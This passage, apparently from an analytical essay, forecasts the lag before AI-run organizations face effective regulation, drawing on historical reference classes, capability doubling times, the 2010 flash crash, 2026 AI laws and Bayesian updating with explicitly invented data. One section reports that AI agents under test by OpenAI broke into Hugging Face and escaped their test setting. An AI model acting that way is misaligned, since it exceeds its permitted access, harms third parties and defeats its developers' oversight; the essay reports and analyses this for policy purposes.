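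Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who has also worked at OpenAI, objected to the term "outside view" in 2021. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, he argued that people had stretched it from reference-class forecasting to cover extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, distrusting strange-sounding claims and several other practices. Evidence that reference classes improve forecasts of building projects does not show that these other practices work, but the shared name makes them seem equally well supported. Someone who says that "the outside view" predicts decades without oversight should therefore specify the method, because an average of past lags and a general suspicion of dramatic claims about AI need separate defenses.

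*Model Combination and Adjustment*, a LessWrong post, responds to the charge of reference class tennis by combining several classes and weighting them by relevance. People do the same when they choose a restaurant in an unfamiliar city using online reviews, a friend's opinion and their preference for one cuisine. The post suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", so that people debate the weights instead of ending the conversation. Freitas-Groff adds that using several classes is informative even without agreement, because it shows which class someone must rely on to reach a high or low forecast. In the table of eight American lags, a forecast of under 20 years depends entirely on new corporate forms.

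This is a good answer to the problem of relying on one class, but it only partly answers the objection about causes. If every available class lacks a mechanism that matters for AI-run organizations, such as the speed of their decisions, an average of the classes will lack it too. The post allows a final adjustment from an inside view. For example, someone who has just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet should expect to enjoy the chosen restaurant less, whatever the reviews said. The post also says an inside view probably works better than a trend for the clock speed of computer chips. Past trends suggested that speeds would keep rising, but they stopped around 2004 because of heat and energy use, as an analysis of the physics could have suggested.

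A later comment on the post complicates this example. The commenter checked the chip industry's technical roadmaps and found that they had listed the main obstacles well in advance, with fairly accurate dates. Yet the editions from 2001 to 2005 projected chip speeds that proved far too high, and the 2007 edition cut them sharply. The roadmaps described these figures as targets, not predictions, but the commenter found nobody who had forecast that speeds would stop rising. A forecaster who adjusts for what is new about AI-run organizations could likewise identify the right cause and still badly misjudge the size of its effect.

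## Judging whether machine speed makes AI a different kind of case

People who say that AI moves too fast for history to be a guide usually mean three things: that AI-run organizations act faster than human ones, that AI capabilities improve faster than earlier technologies did, and that AI spreads faster through the economy. Each could be true without the others, and each would change a forecast differently.

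AI can be unusually fast and still be exchangeable with the historical cases. Under Franklin's test, its speed matters only if it changes how long lawmakers take to act or what their law covers.

Faster action could expose a firm's mistakes sooner and so shorten the wait for an event that triggers regulation. A forecaster can adjust for this and still use the same reference class, which already includes a machine-speed case, high-frequency trading.

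Rapid improvement is a more serious threat to exchangeability. When we measure a lag in years, we assume that the capability lawmakers regulate at the end is roughly the one that came into use at the start. This was true of railroads, which were much bigger in 1887 than in 1830 but still charged customers for moving goods along a track. If AI systems change in kind while legislators debate them, a law can pass after the usual lag and still regulate the wrong capability.

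The European Union's AI Act came close to this. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, with rules based on how risky each use of AI was. Foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers build other products on, came into wide use during the negotiations and did not fit any of the risk tiers. In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) point out that negotiators could add a clause on these models only because the talks were still open. If the models had come into wide use after the Act passed, it might have been largely ineffective against them. Reuel and Undheim also criticize the Act for defining the riskiest models by a fixed amount of computing power, although the final text lets the Commission amend that threshold.

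The effect of faster spread is harder to predict. If AI-run organizations became common within a few years, a large public failure could come early and prompt an early law. But many people might also come to depend on these organizations before lawmakers acted, which would make strict rules harder to pass. Faster spread therefore justifies widening the forecast range, but it doesn't show whether to move the central estimate earlier or later.

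### Measuring lags in capability doublings

The case for excluding AI from the historical class is easiest to see when the lag is measured by how much AI improves during it, rather than in years. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time of this horizon at 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months from 2019 to 2025. Later that year, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave doubling times of about four months.

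The conversion is simple:

number of doublings = response time / doubling time

growth in task length = 2^(number of doublings)

If lawmakers take two years to respond and the length of task that AI models can manage doubles every four months, that length will double six times before lawmakers respond, a 64-fold increase. Models that could manage a 16-hour task when the debate began would be followed by models that could manage a 1,024-hour task, or about half a year of full-time work. The result depends heavily on which doubling time continues.

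| Response time | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if it takes 4 months | Growth if it takes 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 2 years | 11-fold | 64-fold | About 300-fold |
| 5 years | About 380-fold | About 33,000-fold | About 1.5 million-fold |

The extrapolation quickly becomes meaningless. In the bottom row, multiplying a 16-hour task by 33,000 gives more than 260 years of one person's work, which nobody has a test for. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were already unreliable with its current tasks, so even the 64-fold figure depends on a trend continuing beyond the range anyone can check.

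Task length is also an imperfect measure of what an organization can do. METR's tasks are mostly in software and related technical work, and its 50% success threshold is too low for a firm's large decisions. A 64-fold increase in task length does not make a firm 64 times as dangerous.

Earlier computing capabilities also improved greatly before anyone regulated them. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, so it doubled about six times in the twelve years between the start of high-frequency trading and the flash crash. At its recent pace, AI goes through six doublings in two years. The two measures are not equivalent, but the comparison suggests that a 64-fold improvement doesn't by itself put a case outside the class. Trading firms were still trading firms after becoming much faster, but AI-run organizations would be different if six doublings took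 them from setting prices in an online shop to running banks and suing competitors.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to accelerate research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, while people and institutions kept deliberating at about their present pace. Difficult decisions would then arrive in quick succession, and some would be hard to reverse. If technology moved ten times faster than usual, a five-year legislative process would span fifty years' worth of change, and the nearly twenty years Congress spent on railroad bills would span almost two hundred.

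This argument depends on AI doing research well enough to speed it up across many fields. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see rapid improvement on tasks whose results are easy to check, and a growing gap between these and open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This result is for 2026 systems, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer ones.

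A forecaster who is convinced that AI-run organizations should be excluded from the historical comparison still has no completed lags for them from which to calculate an estimate. Any estimate would have to come from reasoning about causes, which might point to oversight sooner or later than history suggests.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known case for keeping AI in the class is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and adoption, when people and firms start using the products and change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they reject "fast takeoff" scenarios.

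This view is compatible with the rapid doubling of task lengths. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their September 2025 follow-up, explains that the framework predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. A better model doesn't remove the need to retrain staff, rearrange a business or change a law. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference make the comparison with the electrification of factories, which required firms to reorganize.

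Both sides can cite adoption figures in support because they disagree about what counts as adoption. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) describes AI's spread as unprecedented. According to the report, 40 percent of US employees reported using AI at work, up from 20 percent two years earlier, and AI took two years to reach a level of use that took the internet about five. Narayanan's slides give a similar figure, 40 percent of American adults, but add that generative AI accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

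Another popular statistic is that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. The *Guide* argues that two months is too short for people to change how they work, and that a year later the number of users had apparently only doubled. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on a given day. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

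The speed of adoption also varies by industry. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), coding assistants became common among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match human accuracy in research often need another three to five years for approval, integration into clinics and training. AI-run organizations could likewise appear first in online retail and software and much later in hospitals. Using a single start date for all of them would then hide large differences in when each industry needed oversight.

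None of these figures measures how many firms have handed their operating decisions to AI. An employee who drafts emails with a chatbot adds to the adoption statistics but brings the employer no closer to being AI-run. A company can also start an AI-run firm from scratch, as Andon Labs did in Stockholm, without persuading an established company to reorganize. Such a firm still depends on human institutions for permits, bank accounts and customers, so some of the limits on speed remain.

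Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organizational adoption. They expect AI to affect jobs slowly because organizations adopt it slowly, but they judge misuse by whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. The same distinction applies to AI-run organizations, since slow adoption would delay a large AI-run insurer much more than an AI-run fraud operation, which doesn't need permits or reputable customers.

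Kapoor and Narayanan were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the labor market but not their view of the risks. Thompson argues that AI develops abilities unknown even to its makers, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, such as limits on what companies may release. A government that agreed with him might act before any disaster, as Congress did with nuclear power, and the lag would be short. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that controls on nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and could be enforced only because the weapons need enriched uranium, while AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. If they are right, a government could pass a law early but would find it much harder to obtain effective powers.

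Other replies dispute how large AI's effects will be more than when they will arrive. The LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* grants that adoption is slow where safety is critical, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how far AI could change what it means to be human. That may be true without shortening the lag. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, sets out an argument that adoption could be faster. Highly capable systems might adapt themselves to each organization, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems, while competition between firms and countries pushed everyone to adopt them.

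So the main disagreement is over systems that don't exist yet. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. The *Guide* had already acknowledged that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens, and that if the thesis fails, it will probably fail completely. But it also argues that self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, since many of the obstacles lie outside the technology. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the major effects to take decades.

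If this view is right and AI-run organizations belong in the historical class, the historical lags in oversight apply to them, and many of those lasted decades. The organizations would also take decades to become important, which would give governments more time to act, but governments would still have to use that time. As an example of how slowly institutions can change, the *Guide* gives American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Kapoor and colleagues likewise call for serious reform of existing institutions.

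### The flash crash and the rules that followed

High-frequency trading is the closest historical test of machine speed. At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion, through a program that matched its sales to trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and then rapidly traded them back and forth with each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The Dow Jones Industrial Average was down 9.16 percent at its lowest point.

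The first control to work was an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which paused trading in the futures for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. Prices then began to recover. The stock exchanges had introduced circuit breakers after the crash of 1987, but these required the Dow to fall by 10 percent, so they did not trigger. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published their full account of the crash on September 30, almost five months after it had unfolded in minutes.

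Later responses came at very different speeds.

| Response | Date | Time after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| SEC rules halting trading in single stocks | June 2010 | 5 weeks |
| SEC rule requiring brokers to have risk controls | November 2010 | 6 months |
| SEC rule ordering a consolidated audit trail | July 2012 | 26 months |
| German law requiring high-frequency traders to have a license | May 2013 | 3 years |
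| European Union rules on algorithmic trading take effect | January 2018 | Nearly 8 years |
| Firms start reporting to the American audit trail | June 2020 | 10 years |

The SEC could issue the trading halts in five weeks because it already had authority over the exchanges, so Congress didn't need to act, and the exchanges already knew how to run circuit breakers. The new rules based the trigger on the price of a single stock instead of the whole market, and they did not require anybody to know who had caused a price to move. The SEC also made the rules a trial, due to end on December 10, 2010, which left room to correct mistakes. Acting this quickly left some large gaps. The halts did not apply in the first 15 or last 25 minutes of the day, and trading in a stock could stop while trading in a derivative based on it continued.

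The crash did not prompt every rule that followed it. The SEC had proposed the rule on brokers' risk controls in January 2010, four months earlier. In 2013, the SEC used that rule to fine Knight Capital $12 million, after the trading firm's faulty software lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012.

The consolidated audit trail was a much larger job. The SEC wanted a record of every order from start to finish, across all exchanges and brokers, because it lacked the data to reconstruct events like the crash. Somebody had to design the system and decide who would pay for it, and thousands of firms had to connect to it. A stopgap called Midas, which the SEC planned to complete by the end of 2012, left out the third of trading that happened off the exchanges.

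In Europe, the delay was more political. A committee of the European Parliament voted in 2012 to make traders leave every order in place for at least half a second, a very long time by their standards. Germany had its own draft law, while the British government and the City of London resisted. The law the EU adopted in 2014 dropped the half-second rule but required algorithmic traders to test their systems, keep records and be able to cancel all their orders at once. Firms did not have to comply until 2018.

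These delays suggest that regulators could respond quickly to AI-run organizations where they all operate through a venue that someone already supervises. An exchange can halt any trader, human or machine. An online marketplace or payment network might be able to do something similar to AI-run shops, but nobody could pause an AI-run employer that way. If regulators first need records of what the AI systems decided, the delay before the audit trail is a better guide than the delay before the trading halts.

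The crash that served as the trigger came twelve years after machine-speed trading became possible but only five years after it began to grow rapidly, so the scale of the activity probably mattered more than the machines' reaction time. Congress has still not passed a statute specifically on high-frequency trading. If only such a statute counts as the response, the lag is 28 years as of 2026 and has not ended.

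### Speeding up only part of the lag

If machine speed shortens the wait for a trigger and has no effect on legislatures, a forecaster can model the two phases separately. Suppose that a capability normally takes 20 years to produce a trigger, on average, and that lawmakers then take 5 years to pass a law. These numbers are invented, like those of the 40-capability data set. If events happen ten times faster among AI-run organizations, the wait for a trigger falls to 2 years while the legislative phase stays at 5:

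usual lag = 20 + 5 = 25 years

lag with faster events = 20/10 + 5 = 7 years

The lag falls from 25 years to seven, but more happens during it. At ten times the usual pace, seven years contain as much activity as 70 ordinary years, nearly three times the original 25. The legislative phase now takes five of the seven years, so the total could not fall below five however much faster events moved. To allow no more unsupervised activity than before, lawmakers would have to pass the law within six months of the trigger.

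This calculation assumes that people notice a harm and that lawmakers then act on it. Let k be how many times faster events happen, and let p be the chance that a harmful event becomes a trigger, as a fraction of what that chance was in the past. Then

average lag = 20 / (k × p) + legislative phase

If k is 10 but only a tenth as many harmful events become triggers, the two effects cancel and the lag returns to 25 years. Harm could plausibly become less visible. A railroad's customers could compare the rates from Gilman and Peoria, but an AI-run firm might charge each customer a different price, and they might never learn what the others paid. If AI systems avoided obvious mistakes, as Branwen feared, that would also lower p. So do public failures that lead to no statute, such as Knight Capital's loss.

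The table shows several versions of the model. Its last column assumes that triggers arrive at a constant average rate and that the legislative phase always takes the stated time.

| Invented scenario | Average years to trigger | Years from trigger to law | Average lag | Chance of a law within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pace | 20 | 5 | 25 | 22% |
| Events ten times faster | 2 | 5 | 7 | 92% |
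| Same, but half as many events become triggers | 4 | 5 | 9 | 71% |
| Same, but a tenth as many become triggers | 20 | 5 | 25 | 22% |
| Events ten times faster, with AI helping regulators | 2 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 97% |
| Events ten times faster, with lobbying adding 3 years | 2 | 8 | 10 | 63% |

If events move at the usual pace, the chance of a law within ten years is 22 percent, close to the 19 percent estimated earlier from all 40 invented cases. Faster events raise it to 92 percent, but only if the harms remain as visible as before. A forecaster who considered the two scenarios equally likely would estimate 57 percent, which would mostly reflect uncertainty about whether the harms will stay as visible. The historical lags cannot resolve that uncertainty.

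The model also assumes that a society can recover from the trigger. The flash crash largely reversed itself, but suppose that one crisis in ten is irreversible. At the usual pace, an average of 0.25 further crises would occur during the five years between the first trigger and the law, and the chance of at least one irreversible crisis before the law would be about 12 percent. If events came ten times faster, the average would rise to 2.5 further crises and the chance to about 30 percent, even though the law would arrive 18 years sooner.

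AI could also speed up the legislative phase or the enforcement that follows it. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments set the results they want, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to build better tools. A private bank regulator, for example, could use machine learning to sample a bank's transactions continuously and check how its AI systems were performing. This oversight could come closer to the speed of an AI-run organization, but a legislature would first have to create the market by law, so the proposal would do more to speed up enforcement than to shorten the wait for legislation.

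In the legislative phase, AI can speed up only the analysis and drafting. If these take two of the five years and AI makes them ten times faster, the phase falls to 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 years, as in the table. Committees, elections and court challenges still take the other three. This is Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about bottlenecks, applied to the government instead of the firm. Reuel and Undheim would change the process itself, with rules that set minimum standards and are revised regularly. They acknowledge that this flexibility could leave firms uncertain about the rules and make it easier for industry to capture the regulator.

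An industry can use the time between a crisis and a law to lobby, as high-frequency traders did. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that exchanges and their lobbyists met British members of the European Parliament at least 49 times while the Parliament was considering the new European rules. The British government set up a 31-member panel to assess those rules, and 22 of its members came from financial services and 16 had links to high-frequency trading. An AI-run firm could prepare a separate brief for every legislator at almost no cost, though it would still need people willing to meet it. Lobbying can also shorten a lag. AI-run firms that struggled to win customers might ask for a regulator so that the public would trust them, as aviation's leaders did.

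## Updating the forecast on AI regulation so far

By early December 2026, the European Union and at least three American states had passed binding laws on advanced AI. Most of the duties in these laws fall on companies that develop AI models. For the Stockholm café, most would fall on Google, which makes the underlying model, and few or none on Andon Labs, which set up the café. A forecaster therefore has to check whom each law binds before treating it as evidence about AI-run organizations.

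### Whom the AI laws bind

The EU's AI Act has taken effect in stages. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and summarize their training data since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2, 2026. The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them, and its fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers are effective, but they apply to the makers of models. The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

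The Act comes closer to covering AI-run organizations in its rules on "high-risk" uses, which include recruitment, managing workers, judging creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. Firms that use such systems have duties too, including assigning competent people to oversee them. An agent like the café's Mona could fall under these rules when it hired baristas but not when it ordered gloves.

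These rules were due to apply in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027, and the rules for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts to August 2, 2028. Legal 500 attributes the postponements to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A firm that handed its hiring to AI in mid-2027 could therefore keep using the same system for years without being subject to the rules.

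In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that share the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both generally require developers to assess and disclose the risks of their models, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) reports that the law takes effect in January 2027, but that audits start in January 2028 and apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and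 $3 million for later ones.

One part of the Illinois law could apply to an AI-run organization. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). A developer that let its models run the company would have to include any catastrophic risks from doing so, but an AI-run insurer that rented the same models would not have to send summaries. The law also reserves AI regulation to the state, so Chicago could not pass the kind of early local rule that Connecticut once applied to a single railroad.

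Colorado tried to regulate users more directly with its 2024 AI Act, which put duties on companies that used AI to make decisions about jobs, loans and housing. In May 2026, before those duties took effect, the governor signed a replacement based on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the privacy group EPIC's complaint that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". A historian who recorded only the 2024 statute would date the end of the regulatory lag to a law whose powers were never used.

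Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. The House's FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would leave states free to regulate firms that use AI. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, is rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and have promised more oversight of AI companies. However, some incoming committee leaders oppose a select panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

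Bills also fail. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill on large AI developers that passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it. Its sponsor plans to bring it back.

The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement instead. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, outside auditors, and a board committee to review the results. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). At a December 3 meeting with White House officials, the companies agreed to hire auditors by December 31 and to have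 minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who has the duties | Does it reach an AI-run organization? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Commission can impose fines | Model developers | Only if it develops models |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Applies from December 2027 | Developers and users | Yes, for listed decisions such as hiring and credit |
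| California SB 53 | In force | Large developers | Only if it develops models |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Large developers | Only if it develops models |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027, audits from 2028 | Large developers | Only if it develops models |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six signatories | Only if it signed |

### Law aimed at AI-run organizations

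Company law bears more directly on AI-run organizations, and so far it has done more to permit than restrict them. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) that American law already allowed software to control a limited liability company (LLC). A founder would set up an LLC, sign an operating agreement that bound the company to follow the software's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no human members. Other scholars doubt that such a company could last, because LLC statutes commonly dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period.

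In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, accepted that Bayern's arrangement was possible and thought governments would struggle to stop it. American states often don't know who controls the companies they charter, so they can't identify the ones that software controls. Companies can also move their registration easily, and states and countries compete to attract them. If LoPucki is right, one state's ban would mostly send AI-run companies elsewhere, and effective powers could come long after the first statute.

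Wyoming passed a law in 2021 for decentralized autonomous organizations, groups that run partly through programs on a blockchain. It let founders register one as an LLC and choose to make it "algorithmically managed", provided that somebody could update the programs. Like the derivatives law of 2000, this early statute made the activity easier, so it doesn't end a lag in oversight.

Other states have legislated against legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. These laws don't block Bayern's arrangement, because the legal person is the company, not the software. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would go further and bar AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers. It would target AI-run organizations directly, but to enforce it, authorities would still need a way to find out whether the human director on paper was making any decisions.

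Courts may hold AI-run organizations accountable before regulators do. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. An injured customer could therefore sue an AI-run shop without facing that defense. The customer would still have to discover the harm, and the law gives no agency the power to inspect the shop's decisions.

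### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An independent investigation by METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The attack is a plausible trigger for AI regulation, and the lag that follows it has not yet ended. The table measures this lag from July 11, when the attack began.

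| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since July 11 |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 days |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | 9 days |
| August | EU asks the main AI companies how they test and monitor their models | 3 to 7 weeks |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House accord | 11 weeks |
| September 30 | Official confirms a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation of AI companies | 12 weeks |
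| October 9 | EU convenes its scientific panel on the incidents | 13 weeks |
| November 6 | EU sends OpenAI and Anthropic further questions | 17 weeks |
| December 3 | White House and signatories set the accord's first deadlines | 21 weeks |

Dates alone can't show which of these events the attack caused. Axios reported that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it on July 23, three days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, so they had probably written most of it beforehand. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) records that Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6. That was five days before the attack, but a historian who knew only the month might think the attack prompted the law.

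In Europe, the AI Act was already two years old when the triggering attack happened, but the power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect three weeks afterward. It is still unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The companies may contest this in court, as railroads contested the Interstate Commerce Commission's claim that it could set rates.

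The EU has so far struggled to find out what happened. Developers must report serious incidents, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. But she told Portuguese journalists that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. In its November questions, the Commission asks how many incidents there were, which occurred in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies changed afterwards, as Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports. If developers with large security teams can lose track of their agents, a small firm that has handed its operations to rented agents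 could know even less about what they are doing.

The attack is weaker evidence about AI-run organizations than about AI developers. People run OpenAI, and the agents were taking a test, so the attack would not settle the earlier forecast question about harm caused by an AI-run organization. Any law that follows will probably concern testing and security at developers. It may take longer than five months, since the historical triggers that led to a law took one to four years to do so.

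### AI compared with data protection

*Accountability in AI* (Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2021) suggests that AI law is moving faster in Europe than data protection law did. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, issued principles on data protection in 1980, and the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995. The OECD issued its AI principles in 2019, and the EU published its AI proposals in April 2021. Percy and colleagues concluded that AI had moved from widespread discussion of principles to EU proposals about twice as fast as data protection had, even allowing for the possibility that the OECD had been late on data protection and early on AI.

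Those dates compare an adopted law with a proposal. Now that the AI Act has passed, it is possible to compare the same stages:

| Years after the OECD's principles | Data protection | AI |
|---|---|---|
| EU adopts a law | 15 (1995) | 5 (2024) |
| Main duties apply | 18 (1998) | More than 8 (December 2027, for high-risk uses) |

AI regulation was adopted about three times as fast as regulation in the comparison case, but its main duties will take effect only about twice as fast because the Omnibus postponed them. The original estimate therefore holds up fairly well, though it is based on a single pair of cases.

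This evidence does not justify doubling the hazard rate, because the comparison starts when officials are already discussing principles and so leaves out the wait for a trigger, usually the longest phase. In the invented model with 20 years to a trigger and 5 more to a law, halving the legislative phase shortens the total only from 25 years to 22.5. Percy and colleagues also saw the speed as a risk, because rushed rules can be ineffective and weak early regulation can give people a false sense of security. However, they note that regulation came too late for radioactive drinks, which were once popular.

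### Updating the hazard rate

A forecaster can combine the historical lags with AI's own record by Bayesian updating. It starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what the forecaster believes about the hazard rate before looking at AI, and revises it as evidence arrives. A gamma distribution is convenient here because its two parameters have a simple reading: a is a number of past regulatory responses and b is the number of years that capabilities spent waiting for them. The average hazard rate is a / b. In the invented data set of 40 capabilities, a is 24 and b is 1,152, which gives about 2.1 percent a year. The update only requires addition:

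updated a = a + new responses

updated b = b + new years of waiting

chance of a rule in the next 5 years = 1 − (b / (b + 5))^a, using the updated values

Someone who doubts that railroads and pesticides are a good guide to AI can discount the history by shrinking a and b in the same proportion. If the 24 responses count as only two, a is 2 and b is 96. The average rate is still 2.1 percent a year, so discounting alone doesn't predict earlier or later regulation. It makes the rate more uncertain, widening the 95 percent range from about 1.3–3.0 percent a year to about 0.3–5.8 percent.

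Let the wait begin in April 2026, when the café opened. Less than eight months had passed by early December, which is too short to matter. Suppose that two years pass and the United States still has no rule that gives an authority effective powers over AI-run organizations:

all 24 cases count: 1 − (1,154 / 1,159)^24 = 9.9%

discounted to two: 1 − (98 / 103)^2 = 9.5%

Before any AI evidence, the figures were 9.9 and 9.7 percent. Two years without a rule barely change either forecast because that outcome was already likely under both. At a rate of 2.1 percent a year, the chance of no rule in two years is 96 percent.

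A rule would be more surprising, and so more informative. Suppose that a second jurisdiction started waiting at the same time and passes a rule at the two-year mark, while the United States still has none. It adds one response and another two years of waiting:

all 24 cases count: 1 − (1,156 / 1,161)^25 = 10.2%

discounted to two: 1 − (100 / 105)^3 = 13.6%

The table adds a forecaster who treats the history as ten cases, the effective number found earlier when regulation came in waves. Each entry is the chance of an American rule within the following five years.

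| Weight given to the 24 invented cases | No AI evidence yet | No rule after 2 years | No rule after 10 years | Second jurisdiction acts at 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.8% | 10.2% |
| 10 | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.7% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 9.5% | 8.8% | 13.6% |

Each new observation changes the forecast more when historical cases are discounted, because it makes up a larger share of the evidence. With full history, the new rule is one response among 25, and the average hazard rate rises only from 2.1 to 2.2 percent a year, whereas with discounted history it is one among three, and the rate rises to 3 percent. Disagreement about whether the past applies to AI therefore barely affects the forecast today, but it will matter a good deal once one jurisdiction acts.

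The calculation assumes that both jurisdictions have the same underlying hazard rate. If Europe were simply quicker to regulate everything, a European rule would be weak evidence about what Congress will do. Coad and colleagues found that countries that regulated one product early did not reliably regulate others early, which is some evidence against this. Countries also copy one another, so a European rule could raise the chance of an American one by more than the formula allows. But a Congress worried about competitiveness might treat European rules as a reason to wait.

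### When a looser end point has already been met

All these figures depend on what counts as a rule. If any binding law on AI companies counts, the lag is negative and there is nothing left to forecast, because the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and California enacted SB 53 in 2025, both before the café opened. An even looser definition would include any state AI law, and a trade group's count in Broadband Breakfast lists 131 of those enacted in 2025.

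Applying a loose end point to the historical cases as well would shorten the railroads' lag from 76 years to 2 and greatly raise the average hazard rate.

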